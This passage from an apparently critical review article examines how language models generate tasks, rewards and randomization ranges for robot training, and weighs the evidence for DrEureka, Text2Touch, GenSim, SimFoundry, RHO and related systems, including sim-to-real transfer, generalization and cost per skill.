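The researchers tested two reduced versions, one without the archive and one without any judgement of whether tasks were interesting. Both produced less varied tasks than the full system. They ran each version three times without training the robot, assuming it would solve every task. With so few runs, an exact form of their statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, so the claim of significance is at the limit of what the data can support. They measured variety with embeddings of the task descriptions and code, which can differ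 even when the robot's movements are the same.

In five runs with training, the full system also accumulated more tasks that were new, solved and interesting. But a language model judged which tasks were interesting, and the full system had already used similar judgements to filter its tasks, which put the version without the filter at a disadvantage.

In a study with 50 participants, human judgements of whether the robot had succeeded matched the system's success test in 72.7% of cases. This result is not evidence for the system's judgements of what is interesting.

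### Interest, learning value and simple rules

The main objection to this approach is that a task can sound interesting without being useful to practise, because training on it may do little to improve performance on other tasks. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task and doesn't test whether any of them generalizes. Some tasks, such as the bridges, clearly helped, but a few examples don't show that a language model chooses better intermediate tasks than another rule would.

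Zhang and colleagues reply that agents also found trivial ways to score well on earlier formulas for interest, and that language models at least reflect a great deal of human judgement. They expect the same problem if a system optimizes directly for the model's ratings of interest, and suggest correcting the model with human feedback. Eurekaverse largely avoids this problem because a course matters only if the policies trained on it do well across many other courses.

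It is unclear how much a language model adds to a simple adaptive rule. An earlier version of Liang and colleagues' Eurekaverse brought back old courses in proportion to their learning progress. This improved its results, but became unnecessary once they had tuned the promotion rule inside each training run. Simple adaptive rules are still in regular use. In *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026), for instance, each simulated environment keeps its own terrain level while a robot learns to back away from collapsing ground.

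| System | Does it face an adaptive baseline without a language model? |
|---|---|
| Eurekaverse | Yes, human-designed courses with a promotion rule |
| FCTS | Yes, Extreme Parkour's human-designed curriculum |
| CurricuLLM | No |
| OMNI | Yes, learning progress |
| OMNI-EPIC | No, a language model still writes the tasks in both reduced versions |

TACL, from *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), is a stronger competitor for the parkour systems. It selects routes across existing terrain, without using a language model. The robot attempts random routes across a map, and a neural network learns to predict from the terrain where the current policy will fail. The system then searches for routes with a moderate predicted chance of failure. This target stays fixed, but the routes that meet it get harder as the robot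 improves. Early in training they stay on flat ground and low platforms, and later they reach the highest platforms.

TACL improved success over Extreme Parkour's human-designed curriculum by 18.5% on the hardest terrain and by up to 39.7% when the robot approached the same obstacles from different directions. The policies had trained on the same map of obstacles, so better use of existing terrain can bring sizeable gains without new courses. Parameswaran and colleagues describe TACL as the closest work to theirs but don't compare FCTS with it, and Liu and colleagues didn't test any system that uses a language model. Both teams measured their gains over Extreme Parkour, but on different terrain, so the figures don't show which approach is better.

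## Choosing randomization ranges for transfer to real robots

A well-chosen curriculum can still produce a skill that works only in the simulator. Training fits a policy closely to the simulated physics, including any errors. Suppose a simulated drawer always takes 5 newtons to slide and the reward penalizes effort. The policy learns to pull with just over 5 newtons, so it fails to open a real drawer that takes 8. Real motors also respond late, and real sensors are noisy.

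Domain randomization, which varies such properties between attempts, is meant to prevent this. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on a widely used simulation framework, lists friction, mass, gravity and joint inertia among the physical properties to vary, and texture, material and lighting among the visual ones. Someone has to choose a range for each property. If the simulated drawers take 4 to 6 newtons to open, the real one is still outside the range. If they take up to 200, more than the arm can exert, many attempts fail whatever the arm does, and it may learn to minimize effort by leaving every drawer shut.

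Wide variation is safer for what a camera sees than for physics. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), policies trained without variation did poorly on a real robot, and varying the background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together gave the best results. But *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also covers physical parameters, warns that large variations can make reinforcement learning diverge. Its method therefore widens the ranges gradually.

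### How DrEureka chooses the ranges

*DrEureka* adds the ranges to the reward design problem. If T is the set of ranges, the aim is to find the reward R and the ranges T that maximize F(A(R, T)), where F now measures performance on the real robot. The system has no access to that robot during training, so it works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 runs an Eureka search in simulation, with a safety instruction added to the task description. This produces a reward and a first policy, trained without randomization.
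2. A program tests that policy in simulation with one physical parameter changed at a time. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these bounds, chooses which parameters to vary and sets a range for each. It does this 16 times independently.
4. A new policy trains on each of the 16 sets of ranges, using the reward from the first step.
5. The researchers run the new policies on the real robot without further training.

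Suppose the first policy learned to walk with a friction value of 1. The program tests that policy at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and the robot stays upright from 0.5 to 5. GPT-4 might then choose a range of 0.6 to 2. Each retraining attempt draws a friction value from that range, so if the real floor has a friction of 0.8, the new policy has practised on similar ground.

The next table shows real values for a walking robot, including one of GPT-4's published sets of ranges.

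| Parameter | Values searched | Bounds after testing | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass (kg) | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift in centre of mass (m) | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Change in gravity (m/s²) | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The tests removed absurd values, such as a centre of mass ten metres outside the robot or gravity that points slightly upward. They did not constrain friction, because the policy passed even at zero, possibly because the simulator combines the robot's friction with the ground's. GPT-4's friction range also extends much higher than the 0.1 to 1.6 in *M3imic* (2026), a whole-body controller, although friction settings in different simulators are not always comparable.

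The bounds describe what the first policy tolerates, and no step involves measuring the real robot. They also come from testing each parameter separately, but a robot that can walk with weak motors, or with 5 kg on its back, may fall when it has both.

### What the safety instruction adds

An ordinary Eureka search selects rewards by their score in simulation, which can favour movements that a real robot can't reproduce. DrEureka tested this on a four-legged Go1 robot with a target speed of 2 m/s, using policies trained without randomization so that only the rewards differed.

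| Prompt for the reward search | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Without | 1.83 | 0.00 |

The policy trained without the instruction was faster in simulation, but the simulated robot dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground. With the same policy, the real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

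The two rewards explain the difference. Without the instruction, GPT-4 rewarded forward speed and penalized abrupt actions and rotation, so dragging the hip cost nothing. With it, GPT-4 multiplied five terms:

R = speed × height × posture × joint limits × smoothness

The height term is exp(−5h), where h is the torso's distance in metres from its target height. A robot that runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 20 cm too low therefore loses 63% of its reward. If any joint exceeds its limit, the whole reward is zero.

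But people supplied much of this design in the instruction, which gave the torso height as 0.34 metres and asked for a level torso, smooth leg movements and joints within their limits. Each of these became a term in the reward. The experiment shows that such advice is valuable, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would have thought of it unprompted.

### Walking on a real robot

The main test was a five-metre indoor track. In the table, every row except the first uses GPT-4's reward with the safety instruction.

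| Source of the ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed ranges and human-written reward | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 |
| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 |
| Full tested bounds | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 |
| Random ranges within the bounds | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4 without bounds | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 within the bounds, average of 16 | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 |
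| GPT-4 within the bounds, best of 16 | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 |

Replacing the human-written reward with GPT-4's, while keeping the human-designed ranges, raised the speed only from 1.32 to 1.35 m/s. Most of the improvement came with GPT-4's ranges. The best policy also matched or beat the human-designed one on artificial grass, on a pavement and with socks on the robot's feet.

The comparison somewhat favours GPT-4, because its policy was trained only for 2 m/s, while the human-designed policy was trained for a range of speeds. There also seem to have been few runs. The researchers trained three policies per set of ranges, each with a different random seed, but *DrEureka* does not report the number of trials per policy. Some results are consistent with one run per policy. For example, distances of 5, 5 and 4.5 metres would give exactly the published 4.83 ± 0.29 for the human-designed ranges.

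GPT-4 needed the tested bounds to choose ranges that worked. When it saw only the parameters' names, 15 of the 16 policies moved so violently that the researchers scored them as zero, and many triggered the motors' power protection. Giving GPT-4 the original search values instead was no better. The researchers take these failures as evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorized the human-designed ranges, which were already public.

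GPT-4's contribution is harder to isolate. In the published example, seven of its 13 ranges are exactly half as wide as the tested bounds, and five of the others are between 40% and 67% as wide. The researchers had already advised GPT-4 in the prompt that the ranges need not cover most of the bounds and that more variation makes learning harder. A fixed rule that sets every range to half the width of its bounds might therefore do about as well. The researchers tried the full bounds and random ranges, but not this rule.

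### Turning a cube and balancing on a ball

In the cube task, a four-fingered LEAP hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The policy received only joint angles, so it had to keep hold of the cube without observing its position.

| Policy | Rotation (radians) | Time before dropping the cube (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4's reward and ranges, average of 16 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.3 |
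| GPT-4's reward and ranges, best of 16 | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.0 |

The best policy rotated the cube about one and a half turns, compared with half a turn for the human-designed policy. The paper calls this "nearly 300% more", but its figures give 2.9 times as much, or 190% more. The average policy rotated the cube further than the human-designed one but also dropped it sooner, so choosing the right policy mattered more here than in walking. People also helped with the ranges by telling GPT-4 that the real cube weighed 46 grams, and it chose a range of 40 to 50 grams.

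The third task had no human-designed baseline. The Go1 had to balance and walk on a 34-inch yoga ball, which the simulator could model only as a rigid sphere. GPT-4's prompt included this limitation, and GPT-4 chose wide ranges for the ball's friction and bounce. The robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average in the laboratory, longer than the 10.7 seconds in simulation, where random pushes and unusual physics made the task harder. A person held a horizontal tether to keep the robot in a small area and catch it if it fell. Outdoors, the robot kept going for more than four minutes on surfaces including grass and pavement.

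This is good evidence that the method can produce a new skill without a finished design to copy. However, the researchers adapted the simulation from a football-dribbling project and included a neural network, trained on recordings from a real robot, that predicts the motors' actual torques.

### Text2Touch: rewards for a hand that feels

A reward written by a language model can also transfer to a real robot when people keep control of the rest of the process. In *Text2Touch*, Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models write rewards for a four-fingered Allegro Hand with touch-sensitive fingertips. The hand had to rotate an object about three axes without resting it on the palm, which faced up in half the tests and down in the rest.

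The simulation had more than 70 variables, far more than most Eureka tasks. Field and colleagues therefore listed every variable with its type in the prompt. They also let the language model scale the bonus for success and the penalty for dropping the object, whereas Eureka had added a fixed bonus afterwards. GPT-4o's best reward produced 5.46 rotations per attempt in simulation with both changes, but less than 0.2 with either change alone.

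Each search tried 20 rewards in short training runs of 150 million steps, and the best reward for each language model was then used in a run of 8 billion steps. The resulting policy relied on the object's exact position and speed, which a real hand can't measure. The policy that ran on the real hand learned to imitate the first one using only touch and joint readings. Field and colleagues took the imitation and deployment procedures unchanged from AnyRotate, the human-designed system they used as a baseline.

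The real tests covered ten household objects in six combinations of axis and palm direction.

| Reward written by | Rotations in simulation, first policy | Rotations on the real hand | Time before failure, real hand (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (AnyRotate) | 4.92 | 0.99 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 1.18 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 1.28 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 1.37 | 25.1 |

All three machine-written rewards beat the baseline, with much shorter code. Gemini's used 7 variables, compared with 66 in the human-written one. But DeepSeek's 38% lead comes almost entirely from two of the six combinations, and its reward did slightly worse than the baseline in two others.

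Performance in simulation was also a poor predictor of how the policies ranked on the real hand. DeepSeek's policy scored lowest of the three in simulation and highest on the real hand. The human-designed policy held objects longest in simulation but failed soonest in reality. Field and colleagues suggest that the faster policies react more to small changes in contact, which helps with the smooth signals from real fingertips but hurts with the simulator's abrupt ones. They did not test this explanation separately.

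### How people selected the policies

These results depend on which policies were tested on the robot and on whether the published score comes from the same trials used to choose the best one.

| Experiment | Selection before the real trials | Selection afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Walking and cube rotation | None, all 16 sets of ranges were tried | The best of 16, reported next to the average |
| Yoga ball | Not stated | Not stated |
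| Text2Touch | Three of five policies, chosen by simulation scores | None |

For walking and the cube, luck probably inflates the best-of-16 scores, as it does in a reward search, so the averages are a fairer guide for someone who can test only one policy. *DrEureka* acknowledges having no method for choosing the best policy in advance. Each policy trains under different ranges, so their simulation scores are not comparable. In Text2Touch, the selection was blind to the real results, which makes the comparison with the baseline more convincing.

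### Using real trials to guide the search

DrEureka's ranges stay fixed after GPT-4 writes them. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) calls this static randomization and contrasts it with adaptive methods, the most advanced of which adjust the simulation using real data.

DrEureka compares its system with two such methods on the walking task. The cross-entropy method tries several sets of ranges on the robot, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next set. Each could test 16 sets of ranges, starting within the tested bounds. The cross-entropy method reached 1.46 m/s and Bayesian optimization 1.28 m/s, both below the average of GPT-4's 16 sets. But 13 ranges have 26 end points, which is a lot to tune with 16 noisy trials.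 The two methods also took 10 and 20 hours, compared with three for DrEureka, which can train all its policies at once.

Searching for rewards in this way would take far longer. With 80 candidates and ten one-minute attempts each, the robot would run for over 13 hours, and Field and colleagues note that a person has to put each dropped object back in the hand. Some candidates could also damage the robot. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) survey programs that language models write for physical systems. They argue that trustworthy evidence about such programs is becoming a bottleneck as writing them gets easier.

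Several recent systems replace real trials with easier substitutes or run them at a different stage. *DexSim2Real* (2026) has a vision-language model judge how realistic the simulator's images look, and an optimizer adjusts the randomization accordingly. This can make a scene look more realistic, but images contain little information about friction or motor delay.

*Causal Reward World Models* tests rewards on real recordings. People steered a robot through successful and failed attempts at three tasks, and in about 96.5% of the pairs of one success and one failure, the generated rewards scored the success higher. The check needs no trained policy and puts no hardware at risk. However, it covers only behaviour that people chose to record, and a policy trained on the reward may exploit it in a way that no person would demonstrate.

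*RoboReward* (2026) trains a policy directly on a real arm, using a vision-language model instead of reward code to score its attempts. The success rate rose from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer and from 5% to 50% for moving a toy onto a towel, with 20 test trials per task. Rewards given by people still worked better. Training on the real arm avoids the mismatch between simulated and real physics, but the policy can still learn to exploit the model's scoring mistakes.

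## Whether generated tasks and rewards let robots learn more skills

The systems described so far save people work in setting up a robot's training. Many of their developers also claim that if language models can write tasks and rewards with little human effort, robots can train on many more tasks, and the resulting policies will be able to do more, including tasks they never practised.

A library of 100 task programs shows that a language model can write tasks, but not that a robot can learn them or use what it learns on other tasks. A robot may learn all 100 with a separate policy for each, in which case practice at opening drawers doesn't help it open boxes. A single policy may also learn all 100 and still fail at a task outside the library.

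### Skills learned one at a time

AnyTask provides direct evidence that generated tasks can teach skills that work on a real robot. Gong and colleagues used it to generate eight tasks, ranging from lifting a banana to opening a drawer and putting a strawberry inside. For each task, they collected 1,000 demonstrations in simulation and trained a policy to imitate them, without any real-world data. They ran each policy 30 times on a real arm, with the objects in random positions. The average success rate was 44%.

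But this experiment produced eight policies with one skill each. It doesn't show whether a ninth task would have helped with the other eight.

Generated rewards also tend to add skills one at a time, because a reward search such as Eureka produces a policy for one task, like spinning a pen, and must be repeated for each new task. The search also seems less reliable on generated tasks than on established benchmarks. Gong and colleagues tested ordinary Eureka on 30 generated tasks of each of five types, with three rounds per search. Using a 10% threshold to count a task as solved, they found that Eureka solved 37% on average, while their own version, ViPR-Eureka, solved 57%. The gain came from starting attempts with the gripper already well placed on the object, so a better starting position sometimes helps more than a better reward. ViPR-Eureka did worse on drawers, where it solved 17% of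 tasks, compared with 50% for ordinary Eureka.

### One policy for many tasks

In the GenSim experiments, Wang and colleagues trained single policies on many tasks. Each policy received an instruction and an overhead view of the table, and chose where to pick up and put down objects. When each human-written task had only a few demonstrations, such as five, adding generated tasks to the training data raised scores on the human-written tasks by over 50%. Wang and colleagues explain that related tasks keep the policy from overfitting to so few examples.

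Policies trained on more generated tasks scored higher on human-written tasks that were not in the training data, reaching around 40%.

The policies in the real-world test were trained in simulation and then fine-tuned on 10 to 25 real recordings of each of 12 tasks. The table shows how often they succeeded in 120 attempts, ten per task.

| Training in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|
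| None | 27.5% |
| Human-written tasks only | 39.2% |
| 50 generated tasks | 46.7% |
| 70 generated tasks | 62.5% |

The policy with 70 tasks succeeded 19 more times than the one with 50, which is more than chance would usually produce. The policy with 50 succeeded only nine more times than the one trained on human-written tasks, and that difference could easily be noise. The last 20 tasks seem to have helped more than the first 50, which is odd, though differences between training runs could explain part of it.

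A policy without the fine-tuning failed every attempt. The test therefore shows that generated tasks can prepare a policy to learn from a few real recordings, but not that the policy can perform a task on a real robot without any recordings of that task.

Adding tasks can also lower performance. In the GenSim2 experiments, Hua and colleagues trained policies on increasing numbers of generated tasks, with about ten demonstrations of each, and tested them on the same four tasks. Scores fell at first and rose only once the training set was larger. One possible reason, suggested by Wang and colleagues, is that two tasks can have similar instructions but require different actions, such as putting a red block in a green bowl in one task and in a bowl of another colour in the next. They therefore decided which tasks to train together by comparing how similar the tasks' code was.

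### Separating more tasks from more data

New tasks usually come with their own demonstrations, so a policy trained on more tasks is often trained on more data too. This seems to be true of GenSim's joint training, so the improvement could come from the larger number of tasks or from the extra data.

The variety of tasks may matter. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports tests of three kinds of policy on five simulated tasks, with a separate policy for each task. More demonstrations of the same task often did not steadily raise success, and sometimes lowered it. If a policy has already been trained on enough examples of opening one drawer, a demonstration of a different task may be more useful than another of the same one.

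*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) tested this more directly. The system, developed at NVIDIA with several universities, turns a video of a real scene into a simulated copy and then varies its objects, layout and tasks. To vary the tasks, a vision-language model proposes things the robot could do in the scene and writes each goal as a condition the simulator can check, such as the marker being inside the cup. A person then demonstrates each task about ten times by remote control, and a program splices pieces of these recordings into many new demonstrations.

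In the key experiment, demonstrations of related tasks replaced some of those for the target task, while the total number stayed the same. The table shows success at the target task in simulation.

| Target task | No added tasks | 1 added | 7 added | 13 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a bowl and cup on a plate | 80% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Store a marker in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 48% | 60% |
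| Throw away trash | 8% | 44% | 44% | 68% |
| Average | 36% | 56% | 64% | 76% |

This is good evidence that a policy can benefit from more tasks without more data. The first added task accounted for half of the average gain of 40 percentage points, and the other 12 contributed less than two points each. Even so, success was still rising on two of the three targets when the experiment ended.

Ranawaka and colleagues measured the 40-point gain from tasks and the 21-point gain from varied layouts only in simulation, although their abstract presents them as real-world results, along with a 17-point gain from varied objects. They tested the varied objects on real robots, where the published gains for individual tasks average about 15 points.

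The experiment also doesn't hold human effort fixed. When the policy trains on the target task alone, all its demonstrations derive from about 10 to 15 human recordings. When 13 more tasks are added, the same number of demonstrations derives from roughly 140 recordings or more. The policy may have improved partly because it learned from a wider range of human movements. To separate this effect from that of the added tasks, the comparison policy would need demonstrations derived from about 140 human recordings of the target task alone.

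### Tasks the policy never practised

The hardest claim to support is that training on generated tasks helps robots with new ones. GenSim tested this on tasks whose code was similar to that of the training tasks, so its success rate of around 40% applies only to similar tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on all ten human-written tasks and tested them on generated ones, the success rate was below 5%, even though both sets used the same simulator, robot and pick-and-place actions.

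Ranawaka and colleagues ran a stricter test on a real robot. They used two versions of π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. One of them, π0.5-DROID, had already trained on DROID, a large collection of real robot demonstrations. They fine-tuned both versions on 13 generated tasks and tested them on those tasks and seven others.

| Policy | 13 trained tasks, real robot | 7 new tasks, real robot | 7 new tasks, simulation |
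|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5-DROID before fine-tuning | 28% | 26% | 37% |
| π0.5-DROID after fine-tuning | 46% | 26% | 33% |
| General π0.5 after fine-tuning | 45% | 29% | 45% |

Fine-tuning raised π0.5-DROID's success on the trained tasks by 18 points but did not change its success on the new tasks on the real robot. The general version did somewhat better on new tasks, but the results don't include its score before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the generated tasks contributed.

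The choice of tasks may explain the lack of transfer. All 13 involve putting one object in or on another, such as a burger in a bowl or an eraser on an organizer, so the robot learns nearly the same movement from each even though the names and objects differ.

Experiments in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), which compares training on more scenes with training on more objects, also suggest that a policy generalizes mainly in the ways its training varied. With a single training object, increasing the number of scenes from one to 16 raised success in unseen scenes by 36.5 percentage points with one training method and 31 with another. On unseen objects, both methods did worse than the original policy, and only the first recovered with more scenes. When the number of training tasks was held at eight, success in unseen scenes was 6.6 points higher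 after training on varied scenes, and success on unseen objects was 9.4 points higher after training on varied objects.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Real2Worlds2Real* that more varied simulated worlds improved generalization even with a fixed amount of robot data. Their worlds differ in objects, layout, background and lighting, so the result supports generating more scenes rather than more tasks. To prepare a robot for new tasks, a generator probably has to vary what the robot does with the objects, and the many generated tasks about matching colours do little of that.

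### Generated data and human demonstrations

The main alternative to generated data is having people demonstrate tasks on real robots. π0.5-DROID succeeded on the seven new tasks just as often before it was trained on any generated data, so most of its ability on them evidently came from its earlier training. In this test, a large human data set therefore helped more with new tasks than 13 generated tasks did.

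Simulated data and real demonstrations work well together for a task the robot has practised. Ranawaka and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5-DROID on three tasks that people had chosen, using simulated data, real demonstrations or both. The policies trained only on real data had 50 demonstrations per task.

| Training data | Stack dishes | Store a marker | Throw away trash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 96% | 20% | 20% |
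| Real only | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Both | 100% | 92% | 96% |

Simulated data did about as well as real data on the easiest task and much worse on the two harder ones. On those two, combining simulated and real data worked far better than using either alone.

Hua and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight generated tasks, such as closing a laptop and opening a safe. They trained a single policy on all eight and tested it ten times per task on a real arm. It succeeded in 36.3% of attempts after training on 10 real demonstrations per task, 42.5% after training on 100 simulated ones, and 57.5% after training on both. The first two results differ by only five successes in 80 attempts, so 100 simulated demonstrations worked about as well as 10 real ones. Combining the two didn't help on every task. The policy opened a box in five of ten attempts after training on simulated data alone, but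 in none after training on both.

Simulated demonstrations can also train robots better than human ones. *DiscoDemo* (2026) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to find successful and varied demonstrations. On four real tasks rebuilt in simulation, a π0.5 policy trained on the system's data succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the best alternative. The alternatives included human demonstrations, planners and other reinforcement learning methods. The experiment tested demonstrations of existing tasks, so it provides little evidence about task generation. But it suggests that a project with a few important tasks may gain more from better demonstrations than from a larger task library.

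### Coding agents that write the policy

A coding agent can also write the robot's control program directly, without training a neural network on demonstrations. RHO, the system by Elmaaroufi and colleagues, searches for such programs in a loop:

1. The agent receives an earlier program, its results and its error messages.
2. It edits the files, runs the program in the simulator and examines what went wrong.
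3. If the new program earns more reward than the earlier one on a small batch of attempts, it goes on to a full set of validation attempts.
4. The search keeps programs that do best on at least some of these attempts, even if their average is poor, and later rounds build on them.

At the end, RHO returns the program with the highest average reward, and the robot runs it without the language model correcting the code.

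On seven manipulation tasks from the Robosuite benchmark, a single session with a coding agent produced programs that succeeded in 13% to 30% of attempts, depending on the language model. The full, repeated search raised this to 70.0%. Success rates ranged from 1% at fitting a nut onto a peg to 98% at lifting a cube and 100% at wiping up a spill.

On LIBERO-PRO, RHO faced changed object positions or instructions after practising only on the original tasks.

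| Method | Success on LIBERO-PRO |
|---|---|
| RHO | 45.0% |
| CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent | 18.17% |
| π0.5 | 12.83% |
| OpenVLA, another neural robot policy | 0.0% |

The neural policies had trained on demonstrations of the original tasks, and their low scores suggest that they relied heavily on familiar positions and instructions. A program that looks up an object's position can cope more easily when the object moves. But RHO's programs also had ready-made tools for recognizing objects, grasping them and planning movements, while π0.5 has to produce movements directly from images. The comparison shows that a program with good tools can beat a neural policy under these changes, but not that coding agents are better at learning the underlying skills. All the tests were in simulation.

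For pick-and-place tasks, which make up much of the generated libraries, RHO's program search is a serious alternative to training neural policies. It is less of an alternative to generating tasks, because RHO needs simulated tasks on which to try its programs, and a person has to supply the code that scores each attempt. A task generator could supply both, as long as its success tests are reliable enough that a search through hundreds of programs won't find one that passes without completing the task.

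### Use by robot developers

Large companies are investing in research on these methods. NVIDIA helped develop Eureka in 2023 and SimFoundry in 2026, and four of its employees worked on Real2Worlds2Real. Lee and colleagues developed their Reward Design Agent at Meta.

Real2Worlds2Real combines several of the approaches in one system. An agent based on the Astra model builds simulated worlds from images or video of a real scene. It can then write a control program, train a policy with a reward it designed, or use a planner. Each method can perform the task directly or produce demonstrations for a policy that works from camera images. If that policy fails in simulation, the agent can collect more data or change the training. Gu and colleagues report that the resulting policies worked on real robots. A person still has to supply the task description.

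These research results don't show that any commercial robot depends on generated tasks or rewards. In SimFoundry, Ranawaka and colleagues write that large robot datasets come from remote-control efforts that often take months or years. Their system still needs a person to demonstrate each generated task.

### What a skill costs

The published figures allow only rough estimates of the cost of each task, because they cover different parts of the work.

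| System | Computing per task | Human work per task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Up to 960 GPU-hours for the reward search | Program the task and its metric |
| GenSim | About 10 GPU-hours of joint training | About 10 seconds of checking, plus 10 to 25 recordings for use on a real arm |
| AnyTask | About 1.2 GPU-hours for 1,000 demonstrations, plus policy training | Describe the type of task, the robot and its workspace |
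| SimFoundry | About 5 minutes per object to build the scene, plus policy training | About 10 demonstrations, plus an optional 3 minutes per object to improve the scene |
| RHO | About $400 in language model fees, plus simulation | Supply the task, the scoring code and the robot's basic tools |

The Eureka figure of 960 GPU-hours assumes five searches, each taking a full day on eight graphics processors. GenSim's training also took up to 960 GPU-hours, or five days on eight processors, but covered 100 tasks. The AnyTask figure extrapolates from one 36-minute session, so harder tasks would take longer. RHO's search cost $2,821 for seven tasks.

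Also, not every task yields a skill. If a task counts as a learned skill only when at least half of attempts succeed, RHO learned six skills from its seven tasks, at about $470 per skill. AnyTask's policies succeeded in less than half of their real-world attempts on average, so its cost per skill would be higher than its cost per task.

Generating task code saves comparatively little human time. At the rates in Hua and colleagues' small user study, GenSim2 would save about 12 hours over 100 tasks, assuming the simulator, object models and planner already exist. Recording demonstrations can easily take longer than writing the task, and 100 tasks in SimFoundry would still require about 1,000 demonstrations.
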